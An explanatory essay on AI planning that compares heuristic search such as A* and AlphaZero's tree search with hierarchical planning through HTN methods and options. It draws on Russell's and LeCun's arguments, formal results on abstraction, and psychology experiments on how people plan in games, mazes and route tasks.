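# Do learning systems plan with abstract steps as people do, or only search with heuristics?

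## What heuristic search does, and why some researchers say it is not enough

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by working out beforehand what the available actions would lead to. Computer programs have done this since the 1950s, mostly by heuristic search. The program tries out sequences of actions in a model of the task, using quick estimates of how good the resulting situations are to decide which sequences to explore first. Game engines such as AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combine search with estimates learned by a neural network. People seem to plan in larger steps. Someone who has to be in another city tomorrow thinks of getting to the airport and catching a plane, and leaves the walk to the lift for later. Researchers disagree about whether learned systems ever plan in such large steps.

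### States, actions and estimates

The sliding-tile puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. A state is one arrangement of the tiles. A primitive action is the smallest step a system can take in its task, which here is sliding a neighbouring tile into the gap. The goal is the state with the numbers in order and the gap at the bottom right. Each action leads to a new state with actions of its own, and this branching structure is the search tree.

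A program could write out the tree until it reached the goal, but trees grow fast. With b actions per state, a tree d steps deep has about b^d ends, so three options at each of twenty steps already give some 3.5 billion. The tile puzzle has only 181,440 reachable states, so a program can avoid this growth by remembering which ones it has visited. Go has far too many positions for that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, puts the number at 10^170 in *If We Succeed* (2022). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called their 1950s program the General Problem Solver because they believed search could solve any problem with a checkable solution. They had not realised that the search is intractable most of the time, as the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

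Hence the heuristic, a quick estimate of how good a state is or how far it lies from the goal. For the tile puzzle one can count how many squares each tile stands from its proper place and add up the counts. The algorithm A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, orders its search by the sum

f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the path so far and h the estimated cost still to go. Suppose the top row reads 1, 2, 3, the middle row gap, 4, 6, and the bottom row 7, 5, 8. Tiles 4, 5 and 8 are each one square from home, so h is 3. Three slides are possible. Moving the 4 left costs one move and leaves an estimate of 2, for a total of 3. Moving the 1 down or the 7 up also costs one move, but raises the estimate to 4, for a total of 5. A* puts all three results on a list and continues from the one with the lowest total. Sliding the 5 up and then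 the 8 left keeps the total at 3 and solves the puzzle. The other two branches stay on the list throughout, and had the promising one run into trouble, its total would have climbed past 5 and the search would have gone back to them. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, A* is certain to find a shortest solution. The count of squares meets this condition, because one slide moves one tile by one square.

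### How AlphaZero chooses a move

A chess player can't use a simple count to measure how far away victory is, and also faces an opponent. AlphaZero therefore takes its estimates from a neural network. For a given position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move, which suggests which moves to examine, and a score between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in the training games, focusing on the moves that look most promising. Each simulation has three steps.

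1. The program starts from the current position and goes down the tree it has built so far. In each position s it follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Q is the average score of earlier simulations through that move, P the network's probability for it, N(s) the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) the number of visits to the move, and c a weight. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The other favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move pile up.
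2. When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, and the network evaluates it once.
3. The program carries the new score back up the path, switching its sign at every turn because one player's gain is the other's loss, and updates the averages.

When AlphaZero reaches its search limit, it plays the move with the most visits, then searches again after the opponent replies. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes the same division of labour, in which one component generates candidate branches and another evaluates them. Together they prune a tree that would otherwise grow exponentially. The search relies heavily on the learned part. In *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell said the network in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had "probably a superhuman ability" to tell at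 once how promising a position is.

### Learned policies, world models and language models

AlphaZero's network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. Russell defines the aim as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game, so training has to assign credit to the moves that led to it. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search visited most and its scores towards the result. Konidaris (2019) reports in *On the necessity of abstraction* that about four hours of this training was enough for chess.

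A policy network is a neural network that maps the current state directly to a choice of action. A world model predicts the state an action would lead to. Researchers call an agent model-free if it trains on reward without an explicit world model, and such an agent can consist of little more than a policy network. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's explanation that a system with a world model can compare imagined actions before it takes any. AlphaZero has a perfect world model of chess because its programmers wrote in the rules, but a household robot would have to learn its world model.

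Language models are harder to classify. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on the text before it. Reasoning models, which developers have released since 2024, write out a long stretch of working before answering. This extra text is a form of test-time compute, the computation a trained system uses on one problem before it answers; AlphaZero's simulations are another. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that a pure language model does no search, and that systems that generate many candidate texts and let a second network pick the best do only a primitive kind. In a keynote published in edited Chinese translation on 23 September 2026, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), he added that no reasoning happens inside the network while it produces a single token, and that written-out reasoning is a way of making up for this. Testing that claim requires evidence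 from inside the networks, because the text itself can mislead in either direction. A model that writes "first get to the airport" has stated a large step, but it may have worked that step out or merely repeated a plan from its training data.

### Driving to work and flying to Paris

Each branch in AlphaZero's tree is one legal move, just as each branch in the tile puzzle's tree is one slide. Planning in which every step considered is a primitive action is called flat planning. In a getAbstract interview with Michael Wiederstein dated 6 November 2019, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell argued that this kind of planning does not look far enough ahead. AlphaGo, he said, can think 60 or more moves ahead, but just driving to work involves tens of millions of motor control decisions. People cope by thinking at dozens of levels of abstraction,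 from small movements of the steering wheel up to raising children and having a career. Machines, he said, "are mostly unable to create these levels of abstraction" and to move seamlessly among them. He listed four breakthroughs that human-level AI still required and named reasoning and planning over long time scales as the most important.

A few months later, during the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020, Russell put the comparison in terms of time on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. If each move were a command to a muscle, looking ahead fifty moves would cover about a tenth of a second. By about February 2025, his example was a vacation. He told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that nobody plans one as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations. These numbers are rough, since fifty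 commands in a tenth of a second is 1.8 million an hour, which makes tens of millions a lot for a commute. But a factor of ten matters little to the argument, because the search tree grows exponentially with its depth.

A more serious worry is that a long series of motor commands need not require a long plan. A driver can turn the wheel in reaction to the road, and so can a policy network. Planning is useful when a choice now depends on something much later, as when the time of a flight determines whether to leave the office immediately. Russell's count therefore shows that flat planning could not manage a whole working day, but a system might still get through the day without planning it at many levels.

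LeCun's version adds a reason unrelated to length, which is that some details of a plan cannot be known in advance. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he imagined sitting in his office at New York University and wanting to be in Paris. The objective is to reduce his distance to Paris, and it splits into going to the airport and catching a plane. To get to the airport he must go down to the street and hail a taxi, and to get to the street he must get up from his chair and reach the lift. Each of these intermediate states is a subgoal, and hierarchical planning sets out the large steps first and then the finer ones inside each. A flat plan, which would specify the whole trip millisecond by millisecond in muscle movements, would take an enormous amount of computation. On this argument it would also be impossible to complete in advance, even with unlimited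 computing power, because the traveller cannot know how long a taxi will take to come or what the traffic will be like. People have to start with a rough plan and fill it in as they go.

By 2026 LeCun had left his post as chief AI scientist at Meta for AMI Labs, which builds systems on world models and had raised over $1 billion, so he has a commercial stake in the matter. His slides for the Brown lecture of 1 April 2026, *World Models*, show the Paris trip as a stack of predictors in which each level generates subgoals for the one below. He gave the latest version of the example in a talk at ETH Zürich, also titled *World Models*, that went online in June 2026. The muscle actions now come every 10 milliseconds, and the upper plan has two steps, airport and plane, which need few details. He allows that at the lowest level, getting up from a chair "could be just a policy", with no planning.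 He called hierarchical planning as a whole "an unsolved problem" and added that nobody knew how to do it, or at least nobody had proved that they did.

Taken literally, LeCun's claim is too strong, as work he co-authored shows. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) and Zhou, Wu and colleagues' *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) both describe working planners with a coarse level above a fine one. Zhou and colleagues report a 135% performance gain over planning with a single-level world model on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. In both cases, however, the researchers decided in advance to have separate levels. LeCun made a more precise claim in 2024 that holds up better, that nobody knows how to train a system to learn the appropriate levels of representation for hierarchical planning to work.

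LeCun and Russell nearly agree on that point. Russell told Carroll that good algorithms, with roots in the 1970s, already exist for planning with a hierarchy that people supply. Manufacturers have used them to plan a month's production in a factory, down to roughly 600 million operations. For Russell, "one of the big missing pieces" is how a system could invent abstract actions for itself. An abstract action is a step in a plan that stands for many primitive steps, whose details the planner works out later. LeCun thinks most present agents also lack the world model that any planning needs, and that language models can give a plan in words only if they have trained on similar plans.

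### Three questions

"Can it plan?" is therefore too coarse a question about a learned system. The first thing to establish is whether it looks ahead at all, choosing its present action by working out what would follow. AlphaZero does, since its programmers gave it a search. Nobody can tell from good play or fluent text alone whether a policy network or a language model does, because a well-trained system that only reacts may behave the same way.

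The factory planners look ahead with abstract actions, but AlphaZero does not, because its search tree contains only single moves, however deep it goes. Whether an action counts as abstract depends on which actions are treated as primitive, and Konidaris points out that chess moves are abstractions for a robot. A robot sees pixels and turns motors, so "pawn from e2 to e4" would have to stand for a long series of motor commands. AlphaZero never faces this difficulty because people give it the board as an eight-by-eight array, together with the legal moves.

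The factory planners did not find their abstractions themselves, and people mostly do not either. Russell tells Carroll that individuals inherit most of their abstract actions, such as getting a PhD or emigrating, from their culture rather than inventing them. LeCun makes much the same point about plans on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he says that someone who had never heard of airplanes would probably not work out how to get from New York to Paris. Neither the traveller nor a language model that took "go to the airport" from human writing discovered that step.

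## What planning with abstract steps requires, and what would count as evidence

Researchers have two main formal accounts of abstract steps like "go to the airport". Hierarchical task networks, which go back to planning programs of the 1970s, let people write down how a large task breaks into smaller ones. The options framework, from reinforcement learning, describes an abstract action in terms that an agent could learn for itself.

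### Tasks and methods

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from a list of tasks. Some are primitive actions. The rest are compound tasks, which the agent cannot carry out directly and for which people supply methods. A method names a compound task, the smaller tasks that can replace it, and the constraints on those tasks, such as their order. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of travelling to New York. One method is to fly, which means making a reservation, going to the airport, buying the ticket and boarding the plane. This method works only if there are seats and the traveller has the money. Other methods are driving and taking the train.

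The planner picks a compound task, chooses a method for it, and replaces the task with the method's smaller tasks. Some of these, such as going to the airport, are also compound, so the planner repeats the process until only primitive actions are left. It then looks for an order and specific choices, such as which flight to take, that meet all the constraints. If it finds none, it goes back and tries another method. Until the planner reaches a compound task, that task stays in the plan with its details undecided.

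Methods also determine which plans are acceptable. Suppose the traveller has no driving licence. A planner that accepts any route to the goal might propose learning to drive first. Erol and colleagues point out that whoever writes the methods can exclude this by allowing the driving method only for people who already hold a licence. But an HTN planner cannot find a good plan that its methods do not cover. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, call the need for a complete and correct set of methods "a major stumbling block". A hierarchy alone does not make planning easy, either. Erol and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the methods, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Such an algorithm does exist if every method puts its tasks in a fixed order.

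### Options

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) start with an agent that picks one primitive action per time step and collects rewards, then add longer courses of action called options. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses primitive actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives, for every state, the probability that the option ends there. For example, the agent can start the option of opening a door wherever there is a door. Its policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can mix large and small steps in one plan.

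To plan with options, the agent needs to know what each would lead to without simulating every movement. The highest value it can get from a state s, choosing only among its options, is

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s,o) + Σ p(s,o,s′) · V(s′) ].

Here o is an option the agent can start in s, and "max" means it takes the best one. The term r(s,o) is the reward it can expect to collect while the option runs, with later rewards counting for less. The sum covers every state s′ in which the option might end, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there. The weight p(s,o,s′) depends on how likely the option is to end in s′ and how long it takes. To calculate it, multiply the probability of ending in s′ after exactly k steps by γ^k, then add the results for all possible values of k. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an option that is certain to reach a doorway in five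 steps gives that doorway a weight of 0.9^5, or 0.59. If the option takes five steps half the time and seven steps otherwise, the weight falls to 0.53.

Sutton and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent could move one cell at a time, with a one-in-three chance of slipping in a wrong direction. It also had two options per room, each leading from anywhere in the room to one of the doorways. With a doorway as the goal, the planner started from the goal's value and repeatedly applied the equation to every cell. Correct values spread outwards by one cell per pass with single moves, but with the doorway options they covered the adjoining rooms after one pass and the whole grid after two. When the goal lay in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not reach it, so the planner used them together with single moves. Values then spread cell by cell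 for two passes until they reached a doorway, and by the fourth pass the planner had good values for every cell.

People had designed these options to fit the layout and supplied accurate models of where each would end. The experiment therefore shows how much good abstract actions help a planner that already has them. Sutton and colleagues also warn that adding options indiscriminately can slow planning, because the planner has more choices to consider at every state.

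An HTN planner works out the details of a compound task by further planning, whereas an option's policy determines them during execution by reacting to each state, as in LeCun's example of getting up from a chair. Compound tasks and options both count as abstract actions, so a system can plan with large steps without planning the details of each one.

### What abstraction saves, and when

Suppose a problem takes twelve primitive actions, with ten choices at each step. A flat planner that tries everything has 10^12 candidate plans. Now suppose that three abstract steps cover the same ground, each standing for four primitive actions, and that the planner has ten abstract actions to choose from at each step. It has 10^3, or 1,000, abstract plans to compare. Having picked one, it works out each step separately, with 10^4, or 10,000, sequences to try per step. The total is

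1,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 31,000,

which is about 32 million times less work. The flat planner multiplies the choices for all twelve actions together, while the hierarchical planner multiplies them only within a step and adds up the results. It can do so because the abstract plan fixes where each step begins and ends.

More levels can reduce the search even further. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that a hierarchy can turn an exponential search space into a linear one, under assumptions that are hard to guarantee in general. One of them is, in effect, that longer problems get more levels. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can meet this assumption because each disk can have its own level. If the number of levels stays fixed, the search still grows exponentially with the length of the plan, though much more slowly.

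The figure of 31,000 also holds only if the planner can carry out the first abstract plan it picks. Bacchus and Yang made this condition precise in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991). A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a solution, the planner can refine every abstract plan into a working detailed plan without going back to choose a different abstract one. Travel lacks the property because "go to the airport, catch a plane" has no detailed version that works when the pilots are on strike, and the traveller has to go back and consider the train. If the planner in the example must try 100 abstract plans before one works, the total can reach 1,000 + 100 × 30,000, or about 3 million.

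Abstract steps can also interfere with one another. Taking a slow bus to the airport, for example, can make a traveler miss the plane. If two of the three steps interact like this, the planner has to work out their eight primitive actions together, which brings the total to about 100 million (10^8) combinations. If all three interact, the total is back at 10^12. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, treat independence as a separate requirement, since a planner may be able to refine an abstract plan and still have to search as much as it would without one.

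They also calculated what happens when each abstract plan has some chance of failing at the next level down. Hierarchies do worst when that chance is moderate. If hardly any abstract plans work, the planner hits dead ends early, and if nearly all do, it rarely hits one. In between, it can carry a plan down through several levels before the plan fails. With ten possible refinements per plan and a 50% chance that each will work, every extra level multiplies the expected work by roughly five, compared with a hierarchy that never fails.

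In the small example above, the hierarchy would keep its advantage even if all but one of the 1,000 abstract plans failed, because trying them all would mean checking only about 30 million sequences. But a flat planner with a good heuristic would not try all 10^12 sequences either, so the comparison overstates the hierarchy's advantage. Bacchus and Yang report that in experiments with the planners ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, abstraction saved effort only where most abstract plans could work, and elsewhere it sometimes made the planner slower. They add that real hierarchies do not often have the downward refinement property.

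### Heuristics inside a hierarchy

A hierarchical planner can use heuristic search both to choose among abstract plans and to fill in each step. In an HTN version of A*, each node in the search tree consists of a state of the world and the tasks still to do, and the heuristic estimates how many primitive actions those tasks will take.

Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write such heuristics as program code and tested them on 180 problems with A* and two related search methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for a problem family in which trucks move crates between stacks. The heuristic adds four actions to its estimate for each crate stacked on top of another crate's destination, because the plan will have to include lifting, loading, unloading and dropping it. A setup the researchers fixed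 in advance solved more problems than either of the two standard heuristics in the same planner. At the 2023 International Planning Competition, planners with heuristics won every track for HTN problems with fully ordered tasks. The 2020 winner used no explicit heuristic, but few heuristic planners entered that year.

A system can therefore use heuristic search and plan hierarchically at the same time. Evidence that it searches with a heuristic does not show the size of the steps it searches over.

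### The abilities involved

To plan with abstract steps as people are supposed to, a system needs six abilities. It has to

- find useful abstract actions,
- predict what each will lead to,
- plan with them while their details are still open,
- refine them into finer steps,
- revise the plan at the right level when something fails,
- reuse the actions in new problems.

A strong argument for planning in large steps is that they require fewer predictions. An agent that predicts one time step at a time feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors build up. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that models of options (actions that extend over many time steps) cover the same stretch with fewer predictions, which reduces the build-up but doesn't remove it. The planner must then represent the state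 in which one option ends and the next begins, and a simple summary of that state can mislead it. If a taxi may end up at either of two airports, the average of the two locations is a point between them where the passenger can't catch a flight. A planner can keep the full range of outcomes, but this takes a lot of computation over long plans. It can also group states into a few categories such as "at an airport", which are easy to plan with but don't record which airport.

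Leaving details open adds a different kind of uncertainty. Erol and colleagues observe that the effect of a compound task depends on the methods the planner later chooses for it and on how other tasks interleave with it. A planner that commits to "go to the airport" has to allow for different outcomes depending on its own later choices.

A planner should revise its plan at the right level. If a road is blocked, it should find another route to the same airport, but if the flight is cancelled, it should make a new plan. An agent that always finishes one option before choosing another responds too late in both cases. In the method of Sutton and colleagues, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again at each step, and drops the option when choosing again is better. For a fixed set of options, this never does worse than finishing each one. According to Klissarov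 and colleagues, however, an agent that can end options early while it is still learning them may learn to end every option after a single step, which leaves it with flat control instead of a hierarchy.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila's HTN planner gives a small example of reuse. When the planner has no method for a task, it queries ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive actions, checks that the sequence achieves the task's stated effects, and turns it into a general method. In a disaster-relief problem, a drone has to rescue a survivor called Maria. The planner replaces the names in ChatGPT's answer with variables and works backwards through the actions to find the conditions they need. It can then plan the rescue of a survivor called John without another query. Learning reduced the number of queries, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before. But the researchers deleted the learned methods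 after each problem, so they measured reuse only within one problem. They had also defined the abstract step "rescue a survivor" and its intended effects, so the planner learned a new way to carry out a step that people had given it.

### Why finding the steps is the hard part

Russell and LeCun both describe the discovery of abstract actions as what is still missing, and research on options gives several reasons to agree. One is the number of possible options. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, an option could start in any subset of the cells, stop in any subset, and prescribe any of the four moves in each cell. That makes more than 10^120 possible options, and finding which ones work well together is a further problem.

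*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) shows that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets a planner finish within a given number of passes. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case, even when actions always have the same effect. Coming close to the smallest set is also hard in the worst case. Particular problems may be much easier, as the four rooms are for anyone who can see the doorways.

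More fundamentally, researchers do not agree on what a learner should look for in an option. Klissarov and colleagues list methods that reward options for helping with the current task, for producing varied behaviour, for exploring, or for carrying over to other tasks. An option that is good by one of these measures may be useless by another. The parts of a hierarchy also change together as the agent learns. If an option fails from some state while its policy is still poor, the agent may learn not to start the option there. It then gathers no more experience of the option from that state, so the policy never improves there.

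Even when a system succeeds in finding abstract actions, the search may not be worthwhile. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the problem without one. In their comparison, a programmer with unlimited time might get the best result on a single program by writing in the processor's low-level instructions, but a library of ready-made functions is more useful over many programs. By the same reasoning, a system has little to gain from developing abstract steps if it trains on one narrow task, and more to gain if it trains on a broad range of related tasks.

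Someone who only wants a working robot can avoid the search by using a language model, which can propose steps that people have already described.

### A checklist for judging a system

Good results cannot prove that a system plans with abstract steps. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions as with options. In familiar situations, a learned reflex can also produce the same behavior as either kind of planning.

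The evidence therefore has to concern how a system arrives at its behaviour. Items 1 to 3 below come from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which applies them to a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. These three items require the system to predict consequences in some way, but not to have a separate world model. Items 4 to 6 follow from the abilities described above.

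1. **A plan exists before the action.** The system represents later steps before it takes them. Researchers often look for this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed where there is no plan. In a network that recites the days of the week, the activity at "Tuesday" is enough to predict "Thursday".
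2. **The system evaluates the plan by its predicted consequences.** If the plan would end badly, the system should change it before reaching the bad result. A plan that stays the same whatever the obstacles is more likely to be a memorised sequence.
3. **The plan causes the behaviour.** Researchers can test this by altering the plan inside the system and checking whether its actions change to match. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports language models of up to 70 billion parameters that carry information compatible with a plan at a line break, yet continue the text on the basis of an earlier word. For a plan that a model has written out, the equivalent test is to edit the text and see whether the model follows the edited version.
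4. **The plan contains abstract steps.** A single step must stand for many possible sequences of primitive actions, with the choice among them still open when the system adopts it. If something blocks one route, the system should keep the subgoal and find another. A chess opening that a player knows by heart may be fifteen moves long, but it settles every move in advance and so does not qualify.
5. **The system learned those steps.** People may have supplied them as methods or as a list of skills. They may also have fixed the number of levels or the length of each step, as they often do in trained hierarchical systems. With language models, the training text may already contain the breakdown.
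6. **The steps transfer.** They should help with problems that the system has not trained on and that require different details. An option for opening doors that fails on every new handle is closer to a habit.

A system can meet some of the items and not others. AlphaZero meets the first three but not the fourth. An HTN planner that compares the outcomes of its candidate plans also has abstract steps, but it did not learn them if its methods are hand-written. Failing a test for an item is weaker evidence than passing it, because a probe finds only the information that researchers train it to find, and they usually look for steps that people would recognise. A network could therefore plan with abstract steps that match no human concept without researchers noticing.

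## How people plan, as the standard of comparison

Psychologists have studied human planning longest in chess. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, first published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot (1978) asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. He had players, from ordinary amateurs to former world champions, think aloud about positions. He found no clear difference between stronger and weaker players in how many moves they considered, how far ahead they looked or how quickly they searched, but the grandmasters tended to choose the strongest move.

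In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon gave chess players a few seconds to look at a position and then had them rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost that advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Masters therefore rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, rather than on better memory in general. These chunks can bring a good move to mind with little search.

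De Groot's finding holds only in part. He compared grandmasters mainly with players who were already strong, which could hide a difference. Neil Charness's 1981 data, which include weaker players, show search getting deeper by about half a ply (one ply is a move by one side) for every 200 rating points. Campitelli and Gobet used more complex positions in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004) and found that skill strongly affected how deeply, quickly and widely players searched. In some other studies grandmasters searched much less than masters, perhaps because the positions were too easy to need much search.

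### Heuristic search in people

Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to infer from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game to do this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions, far too many to memorise.

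The researchers fitted a heuristic search model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces and giving each pattern a weight. It then builds a tree of continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and discarding moves with low scores. In one example, Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the better one and finds a reply for White that lowers the score to 0.3, so it switches to the other move. The model also adds random noise to the scores and leaves out some patterns at random, so that it makes mistakes as people do.

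Forty people played against one another. When the model was fitted to four-fifths of a person's moves, it predicted 40.8% of the rest exactly, far more than a random choice among the empty squares would. It predicted worse when the researchers removed the tree search, the pattern scores or the oversights. It also helped to predict how long people thought. In an eye-tracking experiment with ten players, the squares people looked at correlated with the squares the search visited, at 0.54 on average. Thirty observers who knew the game could tell the model's play from human play only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

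To see what changes with practice, the researchers had 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and players overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and better attention for 46. The weights they gave patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, depth and attention also improved, as did the pattern weights, which had started out worse than in the laboratory.

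In a memory test with 38 people, better players were better at rebuilding exactly the patterns the model uses to score positions. This suggests how deeper search fits with Chase and Simon's chunks. If better players recognise the patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. Recognition and search would then work together, as they do in AlphaZero.

The depth estimates of four to six moves need care, because they are higher than what players report and what earlier studies found. One reason is that the model stops searching at a random point, often long after its choice has settled. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the fitted model extends its tree 636 times per move on average, which is too many to be a literal count of a person's thoughts. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimated depth, but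 the estimate still rises with expertise. Deeper search also does not guarantee better play. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, the extra time made them search deeper but not play better because, according to the model, they also overlooked more.

On this evidence, people who play four-in-a-row do heuristic search, and each step in their search tree is a primitive action, a single move. Finding heuristic search in a machine therefore does not show that it plans differently from people. But the experiments do not rule out larger steps. The researchers' model had no such steps and failed to predict about six in ten of the players' moves, so some players may also have pursued broader aims, such as building two threats at once. Part of that error is due to human inconsistency. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains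 networks on a very large set of human moves to estimate how well any model could predict them, and treats the search model as informative but open to refinement.

Human search depth also varies, so there is no single depth to compare a machine with. *People use fast and flat simulation* compares a model of an expert, which searches about five moves deep, with a model that has a simpler scoring rule and looks less far ahead. It argues that the simpler model describes people who are new to a game. ("Flat" refers to shallow search, not to the size of the steps.) In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people solved puzzles that required between one and eight levels of look-ahead. At every level, their first attempts best matched a planner that searched just deep enough for the puzzle.

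### Planning with a simplified map

People can also make a problem easier by leaving parts of it out before they search. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested this with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with seven obstacles that participants could see. On their theory, a person plans with a mental map that contains only some of the obstacles. The value of a map c is

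value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for someone who knows only the obstacles on the map, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step costs one point. An obstacle is therefore worth including if leaving it out would cost more than one extra step. Seven obstacles allow 2^7, or 128, different maps. The researchers computed the value of each and used the results to predict which obstacles people would notice. They do not suggest that people do this calculation.

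In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings matched the theory's predictions. But people may remember whatever lies near their path, so the researchers designed four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but decisive for choosing it. The obstacles vanished once participants started to move. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze, and the theory again predicted what they remembered. This was still true after the researchers controlled for the answers of two groups who had not planned, one that had only looked at the mazes and one that had followed a trail along someone else's route.

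Heuristic search alone could also leave people more aware of some obstacles than others, because it would draw attention to obstacles near the start and in promising dead ends. Ho and colleagues included their theory in a statistical model with ten rival predictors, including two based on heuristic search and one based on distance to likely subgoals. For each of nine measures of attention and memory, removing their theory from the model caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy.

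*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* shows that people's maps are less ideal than the formula's. Attention spreads to neighbouring obstacles, so whether people can use an obstacle in a plan also depends on where it is. People simplify a maze more easily when the relevant obstacles lie on one side, and individuals differ considerably.

These experiments show abstraction in the map people plan with, which is simpler than the maze, but every action in Ho and colleagues' model is still a move of one cell. They regard simplifying the map and heuristic search as complementary, because a person can run a heuristic search over a simplified map.

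### Where people split a task

Experiments on subgoals provide evidence for larger steps. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) used the options framework to work out which set of options is best for an agent that faces many different tasks in one environment. They concluded that it is the set that makes solutions quickest to find on average. In a four-room grid like the one Sutton and colleagues used, these are again the doorway options. In simulation, an agent whose options led into corners learned more slowly than one with no options.

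They then ran four experiments to see whether people split tasks in the same places:

- Forty people learned a town of ten locations by memorising which were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. The town had two halves joined by a single link. Asked where to put a bus stop that would shorten later deliveries, people chose the two locations on the link 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjustment for chance.
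- Ten people named locations on the shortest route between two places, in any order. They tended to name the bottleneck first, even though it came in the middle of the route.
- Twenty-one people judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route. They answered correctly faster when it was the bottleneck.
- Thirty-five people solved Tower of Hanoi problems that had two equally short solutions. The theory divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Seventeen people more often took the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and seven more often took the other.

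The second and third results matter most here, because they suggest that people settle the crossing before the steps that lead to it.

People also learn from the trips they make where to split a route. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) propose that people group places into clusters, plan a route between clusters, and work out the steps inside each cluster when they get there. This reduces search. It also saves working memory, because people only have to keep in mind the route between clusters and the steps inside the current one.

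In their first experiment, 87 people learned a subway loop of ten stations that had no bottleneck. They practised trips between certain stations more often, which should have led them to group the stations into three clusters. On a test trip with two equally long routes, 58 of the 87 set off along the one that crossed fewer cluster boundaries. The researchers then removed a station, so that the route with fewer boundaries became the longer one. Of the 78 people whose practice trips encouraged clusters that favoured the longer route, 53 set off along it, a significantly larger share than among people who had practised random trips. A flat planner that looked for the shortest route would not favour the longer one. In a further experiment with 127 people, changing the practice trips midway reversed people's preference.

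Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that minimise the length of the route plus the time it takes to find it. Suppose a direct route to the post office takes 6 steps but 60 units of search, while a detour through a familiar café takes 8 steps and two searches of 10 units each. If a step and a unit of search count equally, the direct route totals 66 and the detour 28. The best subgoals give the lowest average total over all the trips a person might make. They also depend on how the person searches, so someone who wandered at random would gain nothing from aiming for the café first.

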